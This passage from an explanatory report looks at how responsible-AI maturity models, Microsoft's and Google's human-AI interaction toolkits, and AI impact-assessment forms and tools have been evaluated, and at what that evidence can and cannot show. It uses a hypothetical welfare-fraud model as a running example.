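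The model turns these recommendations into 60 statements about what a company does and groups them into nine topics. For example, one statement is that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias in its systems. The evaluator skips statements that don't yet apply, such as those about monitoring if the system is still being designed.

For each statement, the evaluator rates three qualities as low, medium or high. *Coverage* is how much of NIST's recommendation the company follows. *Robustness* includes whether the work is regular, properly funded and done by trained people. *Input diversity* is whether the company consults different kinds of people inside and outside it. The ratings count for one, two or three points, and the total gives a score from 1 to 5:

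| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the welfare office tested thoroughly for bias but never spoke to an applicant, it would get three points for coverage, three for robustness and one for input diversity, and the total of seven would give it a score of 3. An office rated medium on all three would also score 3, though it would need different improvements from the first office.

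The evaluator must explain each score and cite evidence, such as a company document or first-hand knowledge. The evaluator must also distinguish between finding no evidence of a practice and finding evidence that the company doesn't follow it. These requirements make the scores easier for an outsider to challenge than survey answers.

Evaluators can average the scores for each of the four parts. Dotan and colleagues suggest that a company with a high "govern" score and low scores elsewhere may have policies it mostly doesn't implement. They also criticise earlier maturity models for expecting every company to improve in the same order. Large corporations may start with a policy, while a start-up's founder may introduce good practices long before anyone writes them down.

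Dotan and colleagues deliberately designed the model not to score whether mitigations succeed. They argue that concepts such as fairness depend on context, so companies need room to define and measure them. They acknowledge that a company could therefore earn a high score while its systems do serious harm. They also expect different evaluators to give very different scores under the current guidelines.

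Trials of responsible AI maturity models have mostly examined whether people can use them. For the *Responsible AI Governance Maturity Model* (2024), the non-profit All Tech Is Human and its partners held an event where 180 active participants submitted 54 evaluations using the NIST-based model. Participants assessed either their own employer from internal information or another company from public information, and the organisers used their feedback to revise the model. *Piloting a Maturity Model for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Ferreira, Grilo and Maia, 2025) tried a different self-assessment, intended to be shorter than the EU's 133-question ethics checklist, in three companies and two research centres in Portugal. The organisations welcomed the model and said it helped them find gaps. People are more likely to complete a tool they find practical, but their approval doesn't establish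 that its scores are accurate.

### What a high score means

Most maturity scores are self-reported, and senior people may not know what happens in product teams. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group surveyed senior executives at more than 1,000 large organisations and found that many overestimated their organisation's maturity, according to BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity*. Anonymous surveys reduce the incentive to exaggerate, but they don't correct for executives who mistakenly believe that everyone follows the policy.

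Companies' public disclosures differ sharply from the executives' answers. Dotan and colleagues cite an analysis of what large companies disclosed in 2022. About 76% reported ethics commitments, specialist staff or public advocacy, but only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% reported keeping a log of incidents. These figures probably understate what companies do, since few publish everything. Actual practice likely falls somewhere in the very wide range between the disclosures and the executives' answers.

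Researchers could check a company's assessment answers against evidence from inside the company. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes an assessment that university researchers carried out with a global enterprise of more than 50 largely independent business units. In such an enterprise, comparing managers' answers with written records could show that a policy they reported doesn't exist. Researchers would also need to examine individual systems to find policies that exist but that nobody follows, for example by choosing ten systems at random and asking each team for its latest bias test.

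Averaging causes a separate problem, because the levels have an order but nobody has measured the distances between them. Suppose one office is at Level 1 for monitoring and Level 5 for policy, while another is at Level 3 for both. If Levels 1 to 5 are scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, both offices average 50. If the early steps prevented most of the harm, more accurate scores might be 0, 40, 70, 90 and 100, and the second office would lead 70 to 50. If most of the benefit came at the end, they might be 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the first office would lead 50 to 20.

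Vorvoreanu and colleagues say that the levels in their maturity model are not evenly spaced and that the lower steps often take more work. Yet they allow an organisation to average one dimension across its teams. If three teams are at Level 5 for monitoring and the fourth is at Level 1, the average is Level 4. This hides that the fourth team's system has no active monitoring, and that system could be the one that withholds benefits. It would be safer to report the lowest level alongside the average.

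Scores from different maturity models aren't comparable. The models CSIRO lists have three, four or five levels and divide the subject into different dimensions, so a company's claim to be at "Level 3" means little unless it names the model.

### Surveys that connect maturity with incidents

Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential* makes the boldest statistical claim, that good practice "leads to" a 39% drop in the cost of incidents and 18% less severe damage. This company survey also reports that 95% of respondents' companies had experienced AI-related incidents in the previous two years, ranging from privacy violations to breaches of regulations, and that only 2% of companies meet Infosys' full standard for responsible AI.

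If nearly every company has had an incident, you can tell almost nothing about a company's maturity from whether it has had one. Comparing costs and severity is more informative, but a survey that compares companies at one time can show only that good practice and cheaper incidents go together, so the words "leads to" overstate the result. Infosys sells AI services, so it gains if companies believe that spending on responsible AI pays for itself.

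The 2% figure also depends heavily on the definition of maturity. The Boston Consulting Group placed 21% of its respondents at the "leading" stage in 2021. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, 8.9% of organisations reached the top organisational level and 0.8% the top operational level. The surveys covered different companies in different years, but real practice is unlikely to have varied this much. Incidents might therefore be linked to maturity under one firm's definition but not under another's.

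PwC (2025) charts "business outcomes enabled by Responsible AI", including better cybersecurity and lower regulatory risk. The survey asked 310 US business leaders what they thought the biggest benefits of responsible AI could be. Their answers show what executives expect, which may influence how much they spend, but do not measure actual outcomes. PwC, like Accenture, advises companies on AI.

McKinsey scores companies' AI maturity from Level 1, where a company has developed basic practices, to Level 4, where it has comprehensive practices in full operation. The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index. Recorded incidents rose by 55% over the same period. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 233 for 2024, and ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Index Highlights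 Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives 362 for 2025.

This comparison does not establish whether maturity causes or prevents incidents. More organisations used AI in 2025, and journalists may have reported on it more closely. The incident count also includes systems from companies that never answered McKinsey's survey. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per system in use for the companies that reported their maturity. Even that would leave out much of the harm, because standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

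### Why a safer company can report more incidents

Maturity may affect how often a company has incidents, but incidents can also prompt a company to improve its practices. Suppose that none of 100 companies has a responsible-AI programme in 2023, and 20 of them have a serious incident in 2024. In response, 15 of the 20 start a programme, while only five of the other 80 start one. A survey in 2025 would find that 15 of the 20 companies with programmes (75%) had recently had a serious incident, compared with five of the 80 without (6%). The programmes would appear to cause incidents, even though every incident happened before they began. Any survey that compares a company's current practices with its incidents over the past two years risks this mistake.

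Selection effects can push the result the other way, for example if rich companies can afford both a responsible-AI team and better engineers.

Differences in detection are harder to correct for. Suppose a mature company has ten incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while a weaker company has 20 and detects 30%. The mature company reports eight and the weaker one six, so the mature company looks worse despite having half as many incidents. Reported counts rank the two wrongly whenever the ratio of their detection rates (here 80/30, or about 2.7) is greater than the ratio of their actual incidents (here 20/10, or 2).

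If the weaker company improved until it matched the mature one, its reported incidents would rise from six to eight while its actual incidents halved. Managers who judged the programme by reported incidents might cancel it.

Maturity models count detecting risks as part of maturity. At Level 1 of Microsoft's scale for identifying risks, only outsiders such as journalists or auditors raise them, whereas teams at higher levels investigate systematically. An organisation can't move up without finding more of its own problems, so its grade and its recorded incidents will tend to rise together at first.

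Detection also distorts average costs. Suppose two companies each have the same 20 incidents: four serious ones that cost $1 million each and 16 minor ones that cost $50,000 each. Both detect all the serious ones. The weaker company detects two of the minor ones, so its six recorded incidents cost about $683,000 on average. The mature company detects 12 of the minor ones, so its 16 recorded incidents cost $287,500 on average. That is 58% lower, although both companies did the same harm. If Infosys's figures are averages per recorded incident, better detection alone could produce savings as large as the ones it reports.

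Independent review could correct part of the error. Suppose an outside reviewer searches the mature company's records without seeing its list of eight incidents, and finds five, of which four are on the list. This suggests that the company detects about four in five of its incidents, so the real total is about 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10. At the weaker company, the reviewer finds ten, of which three are on its list of six, so the estimate is 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It works only if the two searches are independent. In practice, both would be more likely to find the serious incidents, and both would miss cases where people never learned that a model had affected them, so the estimates would usually be too low.

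No published study seems to have followed the same companies over several years and compared changes in their maturity with independently measured harm. McKinsey's repeated averages don't do this, because an average can rise when different companies answer or when the same ones rate themselves more generously. Researchers could count defects when studying older capability models for software, but that work offers only indirect evidence about AI.

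A study of 100 companies could be useful. Researchers could grade each company from documents and samples of its systems, then have the same outside reviewers search for harm every year for three years. If higher grades prevented harm, the reviewers' estimates of harm should fall after a company's grade improves. Persuading companies to take part would be hard, since each would be giving outsiders a list of its failures. Regulators that can already demand incident records could do the study more easily, provided they also looked for incidents missing from those records.

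## Human-AI interaction toolkits and the tests of their advice

The advice in an interaction toolkit is easier to test than an impact assessment because it mostly concerns what users see and do on a screen. A researcher can describe or build two versions of a product, one that follows a guideline and one that breaks it, and compare how people respond. But people make several claims about these toolkits, and each needs its own comparison.

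| Claim | Comparison that would test it | Possible result at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| The advice improves users' impressions | Ratings of a product with and without the recommended feature | Investigators like the ranking more |
| The advice improves users' decisions | Right and wrong decisions with and without the feature | Investigators withhold fewer payments from honest applicants |
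| Giving teams the toolkit makes them follow the advice | Products from teams with and without the toolkit | The team tells investigators how often the model is wrong |

Researchers have tested the claim about impressions for most of Microsoft's guidelines. The main studies of Microsoft's and Google's guidelines did not measure users' decisions or compare teams with the guidelines to teams without them.

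### What the toolkits contain

Microsoft's HAX Toolkit (short for Human-AI eXperience) centres on 18 guidelines, which Amershi, Weld and colleagues published in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019). Some, such as making clear what a product can do, apply when a person first uses it. Others apply during normal use, when the AI makes a mistake, or over a longer period as the AI changes. For example, a product should let users dismiss an unwanted suggestion easily and notify them when an update changes how it behaves.

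The toolkit also includes tools for applying the guidelines. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* collects design patterns and examples for each guideline. The *HAX Workbook* is a spreadsheet in which a team decides which guidelines to implement and estimates the resources this will take. The *HAX Playbook* generates a list of likely failures from a team's answers to questions about a planned product, so that before building the system, the team can design ways to recover from them. The Playbook is a preview version that covers only language products, such as chatbots and text prediction.

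The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's PAIR research team, has longer explanations. Its six chapters cover user needs, data, users' understanding of the system, explanations and trust, feedback and control, and errors. Each chapter has a worksheet, and the guidebook also offers design patterns, case studies and a workshop kit. In one exercise from PAIR's *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide*, participants write good and bad headlines that their product's data might lead to. Google has updated the guidebook since 2019. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025) reproduces the guidebook's current principles, which include advice on which tasks users will want to delegate to an AI and when they should keep full control.

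Neither toolkit requires a team to get outside approval before leaving out a guideline because it costs too much.

### From a guideline to a screen

Microsoft's Guideline 2 is to "make clear how well the system can do what it can do", which means helping users understand how often the AI makes mistakes. At the welfare office, the investigator's screen shows only a risk score, such as 87, next to each application.

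The office would start with the Workbook while it was still defining what the system must do. Designers, engineers, data scientists and managers would go through the guidelines together and select the relevant ones. For each guideline, they would list what they need from the interface, the model, the data and the engineers, and estimate the effort as small, medium or large. Putting a sentence about errors on the screen would be a small job, but finding the error rate would probably be a large one, because the office would have to link the result of every investigation to the original flag. The team would then decide whether Guideline 2 would benefit users enough to justify the effort.

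The Design Library has four patterns for this guideline. A team can use cautious wording, avoid numbers that look more precise than the system is, report how well the system performs, or alert users when it is likely to perform badly. For performance reports, Microsoft's *Report system performance information* recommends using units that users understand and making clear what the figures mean in practice. It warns against figures that users can't find and overall figures that hide poor performance under particular conditions.

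Following this advice, the office could add a sentence to the screen: "Of the last 1,000 flagged applications, investigators found a false statement in 550." But suppose 200 of those applications came from self-employed people, and investigators found a false statement in only 60. A flag on a self-employed applicant would then be wrong 70% of the time, compared with about 39% for everyone else. The team should report both figures. It should also show an alert on each self-employed applicant's file, because according to Microsoft's page, it is a common mistake to use a performance report in place of such alerts.

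The guideline also allows much weaker measures. In Microsoft's *Contoso* example, a hypothetical writing product highlights numbers and dates in text from the language model GPT-3 because the model sometimes gets them wrong. The highlighting at least shows users where to look. But Microsoft's *Make clear how well a system can do what it can do* (2024) also presents a Google search disclaimer, "Generative AI is experimental", as an application of Guideline 2. The disclaimer links to more information, but by itself it doesn't show users how often the answers are wrong or which ones to check. The welfare office could add a similar sentence with little effort and mark the guideline as complete.

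It is hard to say whether "following Guideline 2" works, because it can mean measures as different as a disclaimer and a separate error rate for self-employed applicants. On the same page, Microsoft warns that attempts to stop people relying too much on AI can backfire, and advises teams to test any such attempt with the system's actual users.

### How Microsoft chose and checked its guidelines

The guidelines predate current language models. Amershi and colleagues collected 168 recommendations from companies' guidance, public articles and research papers. They sorted these into 35 concepts and removed those that were too vague, too specific to one type of product or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then tried these on 13 products or features, and the team merged, split and removed guidelines until it had 18. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction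 Guidelines* (2020) compared the guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its set.

Amershi and colleagues removed some recommendations because they could not find any product that followed them. One was to be especially conservative at the beginning, which they considered important for people who build models but hard to observe or design for in an interface. This is a sensible way to write guidelines for interface designers, but it leaves out some of the most protective options. For example, the welfare office could start by withholding payment in only the 100 highest-scoring cases each month, which might spare more honest applicants than any change to the screen.

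Next, 49 design practitioners and researchers tested the guidelines on 20 popular products, including email filters, navigation apps and voice assistants. Each participant took one feature of a product they knew and looked for places where it followed or broke each guideline. After the researchers removed duplicates and corrected misunderstandings, 785 examples remained:

| Participants' judgement | Examples |
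|---|---|
| The product follows the guideline | 313 |
| The product breaks it | 277 |
| Neutral | 89 |
| The guideline does not apply | 106 |

Participants found examples of each guideline in most of the product categories. In activity trackers, for instance, they reported no examples of cautious updating, which one participant said was hard to judge in a single session. Guideline 2 was among those that products often broke. One navigation app gave arrival times without indicating how accurate they were.

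Participants disagreed most about social norms and bias. One thought a navigation app could not be biased unless its users disliked the fastest route. Another pointed out that the walking directions assumed a healthy person's speed, with no way to change it. Amershi and colleagues concluded that a diverse group of evaluators helps identify such problems. A welfare office that asked only its own designers to apply the guidelines could easily miss problems that a disabled applicant would notice.

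Finally, 11 experts compared the old and new wording of nine revised guidelines and preferred the new wording for eight. Five of the experts still found it somewhat hard to distinguish Guideline 1, which covers what the system can do, from Guideline 2, which covers how well it does it.

This work shows that designers can understand most of the guidelines and find uses for them in many products. It did not test whether products that follow them are better for anyone. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that a system can follow their guidelines on norms and bias and still seriously affect people's lives or livelihoods. The guidelines are mainly about the person who operates the product, who at the welfare office is the investigator. The office could give its investigators an excellent interface and still leave honest applicants without rent money.

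### How people rated products that follow the guidelines

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (2023), Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues tested the guidelines on ordinary users. They ran a separate survey for each of the 18 guidelines, each with about 72 US participants from a paid online platform. Every participant read descriptions of two fictional office products that differed only in that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. For half the participants, both products worked well most of the time, while for the rest they worked well only sometimes.

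Participants rated each product on 13 measures, including how much they trusted it, how in control they felt and how useful it seemed. They then saw both descriptions side by side and chose the one they would prefer to use.

Two surveys failed because participants did not perceive the intended difference between the products. In the other 16, 1,043 people passed the attention checks, and 904 of them (87%) preferred the product that followed the guideline. The results varied widely between guidelines:

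| Guideline | Difference between the products | Preferred the product that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the AI's behaviour | An explanation of suggested charts was available or not | 98% |
| Make the AI easy to call up | There was a button to request slide designs or not | 97% |
| Reduce social bias | Image searches for doctors and chief executives showed varied people, or no women or people of colour | 94% |
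| Make correction easy | Users could edit a suggested slide layout or not | 93% |
| Match social norms | The product wrote "Consider using..." or "You made a mistake" | 74% |
| Show relevant information | Definitions of acronyms came from the user's workplace or a standard dictionary | 61% |

Random assignment to the two performance levels and careful control of the descriptions make this good evidence about first impressions. However, some of the comparisons are not very demanding, since most people will choose a product with an extra button over an otherwise identical one. Side-by-side choices can also make a small advantage look large. For Guideline 1, 86% of participants preferred the product that described its abilities clearly, but none of the differences on the 13 ratings was statistically significant.

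Participants who preferred the product that broke a guideline often had good reasons. Some did not want an email program to track their activity to decide when to hold back notifications. Others wanted to see every definition of an acronym instead of letting the software choose. Of the 18 people who preferred the blunt writing assistant, 13 liked its tone, and some took it as a sign of confidence. This is worrying because an AI can sound confident when it is wrong.

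Guideline 2 was one of the two failures. The product that followed it introduced its slide designs with "Here are designs you might like", while the other used "Here are designs you will like". Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not think it indicated how well the product might perform. At most 18 people, or 30%, could have understood the message as intended. Yet the Design Library recommends cautious language as one way to apply Guideline 2, and a participant in the 2019 study judged similar wording in a music app ("we think you'll like") to be a clear application of it. Designers may recognise such wording as a warning that many users miss.

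The researchers tested only one subtle wording, so the failed survey does not show that informing users about errors is useless. A sentence such as "450 of the last 1,000 flags were wrong" would be much harder to miss. The survey does support Microsoft's advice to test these measures on real users. The pilot study, which had five people for each version of the descriptions, did not reveal the problem.

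The participants were more positive about AI than the US public. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and two of those three had helped write the guidelines. The surveys were done by 2021, when *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* reanalysed the same 1,043 responses. People who have since spent years using chatbots might respond differently.

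### Whether users make better decisions

A good impression of a product can make decisions worse if it leads people to accept answers they should have rejected, a problem researchers call over-reliance. In the survey about explanations, participants rated the product as more trustworthy when they read that an explanation was available, even though they never saw it. Li and colleagues recognise the danger and cite earlier research in which explanations led people to trust AI too much or made people and AI perform worse together. At the welfare office, a button marked "Why was this flagged?" might make investigators more confident in the model even if they never pressed it.

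The same survey found that the explanation increased trust slightly more when the AI performed badly, but the difference was too small to matter by the researchers' own standard. A larger difference would benefit only a company that wants people to keep using a weak product, because investigators should trust a model less when it makes more mistakes.

To find out whether an interface measure improves decisions, researchers need cases where they know the right answer, and they need to report mistakes in both directions. Suppose investigators initially review 100 flagged applications, 55 with false statements and 45 from honest people, and decide whether to withhold each payment. The office then adds a general warning that the model is often wrong.

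| Investigators' decisions | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Payments withheld from the 55 applicants with false statements | 55 | 45 |
| Payments withheld from the 45 honest applicants | 30 | 20 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 70 | 70 |

The warning reduces over-reliance, since investigators now accept 20 wrong flags instead of 30. But they also reject 10 correct flags, so they make no more correct decisions than before. The office might still consider this an improvement if it cares most about honest people losing rent money. The warning would look like a clear success in a study that reported only over-reliance and useless in one that reported only accuracy.

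A general warning doesn't help investigators tell the wrong flags from the right ones. The alert for self-employed applicants might do better, because it would lead investigators to doubt the model in the cases where it performs worst. It could also do harm, for example if dishonest applicants learned that claiming to be self-employed made investigators more lenient. The office would have to measure both effects.

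*Engaging with AI* (2025) is a more recent experiment on measures of this kind. Participants had to choose meals suitable for people with type 2 diabetes. The experimental conditions included written explanations, visual explanations, the AI's confidence level, human feedback, and questions from the AI. Afterwards, participants used scales from 1 to 7 to rate their satisfaction with the AI, how clear, reliable and accurate they found it, and how much the confidence levels or the AI's questions had helped them. These ratings are useful for comparing impressions, but a participant could give the confidence levels a 7 and still have chosen the wrong meal, so only the meal choices can show whether a measure improved decisions.

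Some of the toolkits' advice is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for the user. The surveys by Li and colleagues described features such as slide designs and word suggestions, where users see the output before it has any consequences, so being able to edit it is enough. Editing a letter that stops someone's benefits doesn't help once an agent has sent it, so the user would need a chance to check it first.

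Accuracy figures can also mislead users about agents. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a task takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent and the agent doesn't correct them, it will complete only about 67% of tasks without a mistake (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). A screen reporting 98% accuracy would be correct about the steps but would mislead most users about the task. Microsoft's advice to report performance in units that users understand still applies, but the team would have to measure whole tasks to follow it.

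### Whether teams follow the advice

*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 people who had used Google's guidebook. They worked on 23 product teams at 14 organisations, and 16 of them worked at Google. Most were designers, user researchers or product managers. The study included no engineers or data scientists, who would have to do much of the work the guidelines require.

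Practitioners often used the guidebook for purposes other than designing a product. They gave talks and taught courses based on it, and 11 of the 23 teams had consulted it while writing guidelines of their own. Several people used it to win arguments. One product manager said that without such principles, a discussion about a feature could come down to personal preference. A researcher whose colleagues doubted the findings of an interview study could point out that the findings matched the guidebook.

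Many participants also reported changes to products. One design manager's team gave users explanations, more control and more ways to send feedback, based on the guidebook's chapters. The toolkit is meant to produce changes like these, and the guidebook plausibly contributed, but the interviews can't show how many of the changes the teams would have made anyway. Everyone in the study had experience with the guidebook and many had become advocates for it, so the sample leaves out teams that never opened it. This probably makes the guidebook look more influential than it is.

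The teams had trouble measuring results. Participants mostly described success in terms of adoption, satisfaction, engagement, and how quickly or often users completed tasks. These are reasonable goals for many products, but they don't measure harm to people who aren't users. For example, investigators might adopt the welfare model enthusiastically and process cases faster while a larger number of honest applicants missed their rent.

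Even with the guidebook, most participants noticed serious problems only during testing or after launch. A user researcher reported learning most in late internal tests of a live feature, when changes were already expensive. On another team, a user researcher's colleagues questioned whether the first version of the product needed explanations, so the design team made its case by testing a few concepts with users. Few participants used the chapter on data, and most said this was because they worked with models that someone else had already trained. A welfare office that bought its model from a vendor might skip the chapter for the same reason, even though biased training data could be the main cause of its wrongful flags.

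Microsoft's Playbook addresses late discovery by having teams consider failures before they build anything. *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* reports that an evaluation demonstrated the Playbook's "potential" to encourage teams to plan for failures as well as for ideal use. This is a weaker claim than saying that teams with the Playbook release products with fewer failures.

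A company with many AI products could test the stronger claim. It could give the toolkit to half its teams, chosen at random, and let the other half work as usual. Before release, evaluators who did not know which teams had the toolkit could count how often each product followed or broke the guidelines, much as participants did in the 2019 study. The main difficulty would be keeping the advice from reaching the other teams, since Yildirim and colleagues found that most people had heard about the guidebook from colleagues or other professional contacts. Assigning whole departments instead of single teams would reduce this problem, but the test would need more teams.

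Some of the practitioners also used the guidebook to decide whether a product needed AI at all. A product manager described a data science team that was trying to predict when a search had loaded all its results. User research showed that people cared only about the first three results, so they didn't need the prediction. Five participants said the guidance helped them judge whether AI suited a problem or whether simple rules would do. For the welfare office, that could mean replacing the model with a few published rules that applicants could read and challenge. But one designer told the researchers that many projects already included machine learning when they joined, which left little opportunity to ask whether to use it.

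## Trials in which people filled in impact assessments

Researchers can test part of an impact assessment without waiting for a product launch by giving people a form and a system to assess, then recording which harms they recognise and which mitigations they propose. The trials so far suggest that forms influence which harms people think of, and that software can help them list more. None recorded whether a product changed as a result.

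### Three existing forms in a classroom

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, studied 38 students in a university course on the ethics of AI. They randomly assigned the students to teams of three or four, in which each student played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users. Each team had one 80-minute online class to complete one of three forms: Canada's AIA, Microsoft's template or a form from the US Chief Information Officers Council. All the teams assessed an imaginary AI agent that could hold realistic video conversations. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product, and the other half assessed its use in conducting first-round job interviews.

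The students answered the same questions before and after the exercise. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, while their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also came to see machine-learning experts as more responsible for preventing harm.

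Of the 19 students whose level of concern changed, 15 became more concerned. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But teammates influenced each other. The study also had no comparison group that discussed the product for as long without a form, so an hour of talking about what could go wrong might have worried the students just as much. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests and treat their numbers only as suggestive.

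The differences between the forms are more convincing. Microsoft's template explicitly covers stereotyping, and five students who used it listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, while nobody who used another form did. Only the US form has a question about children, and several students who used it worried about the agent's effect on them. Because the students were assigned to teams at random, the forms probably caused these differences.

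This also means people may overlook whatever a form leaves out. If the welfare office's form covered data security but not late rent payments, the team could complete it carefully and still miss the main harm.

After the exercise, more students suggested specific mitigations, but students also complained that the forms gave them little help in choosing any. One student noticed that many of Canada's mitigation questions only concern whether a procedure exists, so a department could get credit for a useless one. Others did not understand how Canada's form turned their answers into a score. Teams assessing the general-purpose agent had particular trouble, because who it might harm depended on how customers used it.

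Many students said they knew too little about the product to answer properly. This was partly because they had only a one-paragraph description, but real teams also lack information when they assess an early idea.

### Templates designed with practitioners

In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed a template with its intended users, 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. They based it on the EU AI Act, NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. It covers an AI system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance.

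To evaluate the new template, eight other practitioners and five other experts read two finished reports about an AI app for meetings. One used the template and the other used a generic structure from earlier assessments. The readers had up to 15 minutes for each report and then rated it on 12 statements. They found the report based on the new template more complete and broader in scope, but both reports about equally suitable for people in different jobs.

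The two reports had mostly the same content, so comparing them was a reasonable test of how to organise a report. The comparison did not test whether the template helps anyone find harms, because the readers never completed it. The researchers filled it in with information from two practitioners who had worked on the app. The readers nevertheless rated both templates as easy to complete.

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes a more realistic test. Its Societal Impact Assessment template is for industry researchers, whose work may later become part of a product. The template has 16 questions and came out of design sessions with 25 such researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment. Fifteen research interns then had a week to complete it for their own projects. They took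 about 80 minutes on average, though one finished in 25 minutes, having written 147 words, and two took two and a half hours.

The interns gave the template an average of 4.07 out of 5 for helping them identify negative impacts, but 3.67 for helping them prepare mitigations. All 15 would recommend it to other researchers, yet only seven agreed they would use it again. Many found it too long. One intern said they would complete it if their team were going to discuss it in a meeting, but perhaps not voluntarily.

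One intern was building technology for blind people and had assumed that it could do no harm. While filling in the template, the intern thought of several unintended consequences and said they would change the design to reduce them. This is the effect an assessment should have, but it was one person's stated plan, and nobody checked whether the design changed. The study also had no comparison group, so the interns might have noticed the same problems by thinking for 80 minutes without the template.

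### Companies that tried out a draft law

In autumn 2020, ten European AI start-ups tried out a draft law that would have required impact assessments for risky automated decisions. *AI Impact Assessment: A Policy Prototyping Experiment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) describes the trial, which Facebook supported through a programme called Open Loop. Each company chose one of its own products. Two took part only in the first week. The other eight carried out a simplified assessment using the text of the law, and two weeks later received a "playbook" with step-by-step instructions, a list of values, types of harm and examples of mitigations.

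With only the law to guide them, the companies mainly found technical risks such as biased data and inaccurate models. They paid much less attention to broader effects on people and society. Feedzai, which detects fraud in bank account applications, was an exception. It recognised that wrongly rejecting honest people could shut them out of financial services, and that this could affect some groups more than others. The welfare model could cause a very similar harm.

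After reading the playbook, all the companies said they would revise their assessments. RiAtlas, which makes software for monitoring patients, realised that insurers might use its results to set the terms of individual policies. Rogervoice, which transcribes phone calls for deaf people, recognised that its product might work less well for some accents and age groups.

The playbook probably helped, since several companies said that particular items on its lists made them think of new risks. But they received it after two weeks of thinking about the subject, and they could have come up with some of the same ideas just by having more time. Giving the playbook to half the companies at the start would have been a better design.

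The companies also skipped steps. Before they had the playbook, 60% had identified possible changes and mitigations, and only 40% had considered the consequences of those measures. Probably only five of the eight companies that stayed in the trial answered, because every percentage reported for the ten steps is a multiple of 20 and 60% of eight is not a whole number.

Most companies estimated that an assessment would take between five and 50 hours, but they had not done a full one and left out the work of changing the product. All of them would involve legal and technical staff, and some would also need outside lawyers. Even 50 hours is little more than one person's working week, which seems reasonable for a system that decides who can open a bank account. Andrade and Kontschieder note that a comprehensive assessment of a complex system can take from three months to more than a year.

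Facebook had an interest in the outcome because it had proposed this kind of self-assessment as an alternative to the European Commission's plan for regulators or outside auditors to check some systems before release. The report recommends that lawmakers use a risk assessment procedure rather than fixed categories to determine which systems are high-risk. The trial can't support this recommendation because no company tried using fixed categories.

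### Software that suggests harms

Tools built on language models can produce examples for a particular product, whereas a playbook offers every team the same ones. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several such tools. AHA! generates examples of how an AI system's failures could harm different groups of people. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) calls these examples vignettes. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the EU AI Act's risk categories. BLIP collects and summarises online articles about the undesirable effects of technology. Another tool, RiskRAG, generates risks from information about an AI model.

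*Farsight* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a tool that works inside the software people use to write prompts for AI products. The tool shows news reports of related incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit or delete. The researchers compared it with a simpler version, Farsight Lite, and with a written guide that combined Microsoft's method for anticipating harms with a list of 20 types of harm.

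All 42 participants worked at Google. They first had ten minutes to list the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Each then used one of the three aids to assess software that detects toxic text. Finally, they had another ten minutes to list the possible harms of an article summariser, again without help. The table shows how many more harms they listed in the final task than in the first.

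| Aid used in the middle task | Participants | Average change in harms listed |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

Practice alone can't explain the improvement, because people with the written guide had the same practice and did not improve. The researchers tested each group's change against zero, not against the other groups' changes, but the gap is large enough that a direct comparison would probably favour the software too. In another comparison, 28 people used both the guide and one version of the software, and they recorded about four more harms per person with the software. Those totals include harms that the software wrote and the participant accepted.

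It is less clear whether the harms were more relevant. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average scores did not differ significantly between the aids. However, the raters barely agreed with each other, reaching 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With scores this unreliable, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

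Some evidence suggests that the harms participants identified became more varied. Most participants first thought of technical failures. After using Farsight, more considered misuse, people who never use the product, and harms that lead to other harms. The written guide had a weaker effect on all three, though it was slightly better than Farsight Lite at making participants think about people who never use the product.

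Farsight did not suggest mitigations, and some participants found a long list of unsolved problems discouraging. One said they might reconsider whether their product was worth developing. The paper does not report that any participant abandoned a product. Its only example of someone doing so is Rosa, a fictional teacher used to show how the tool works.

### Teams with and without AI help

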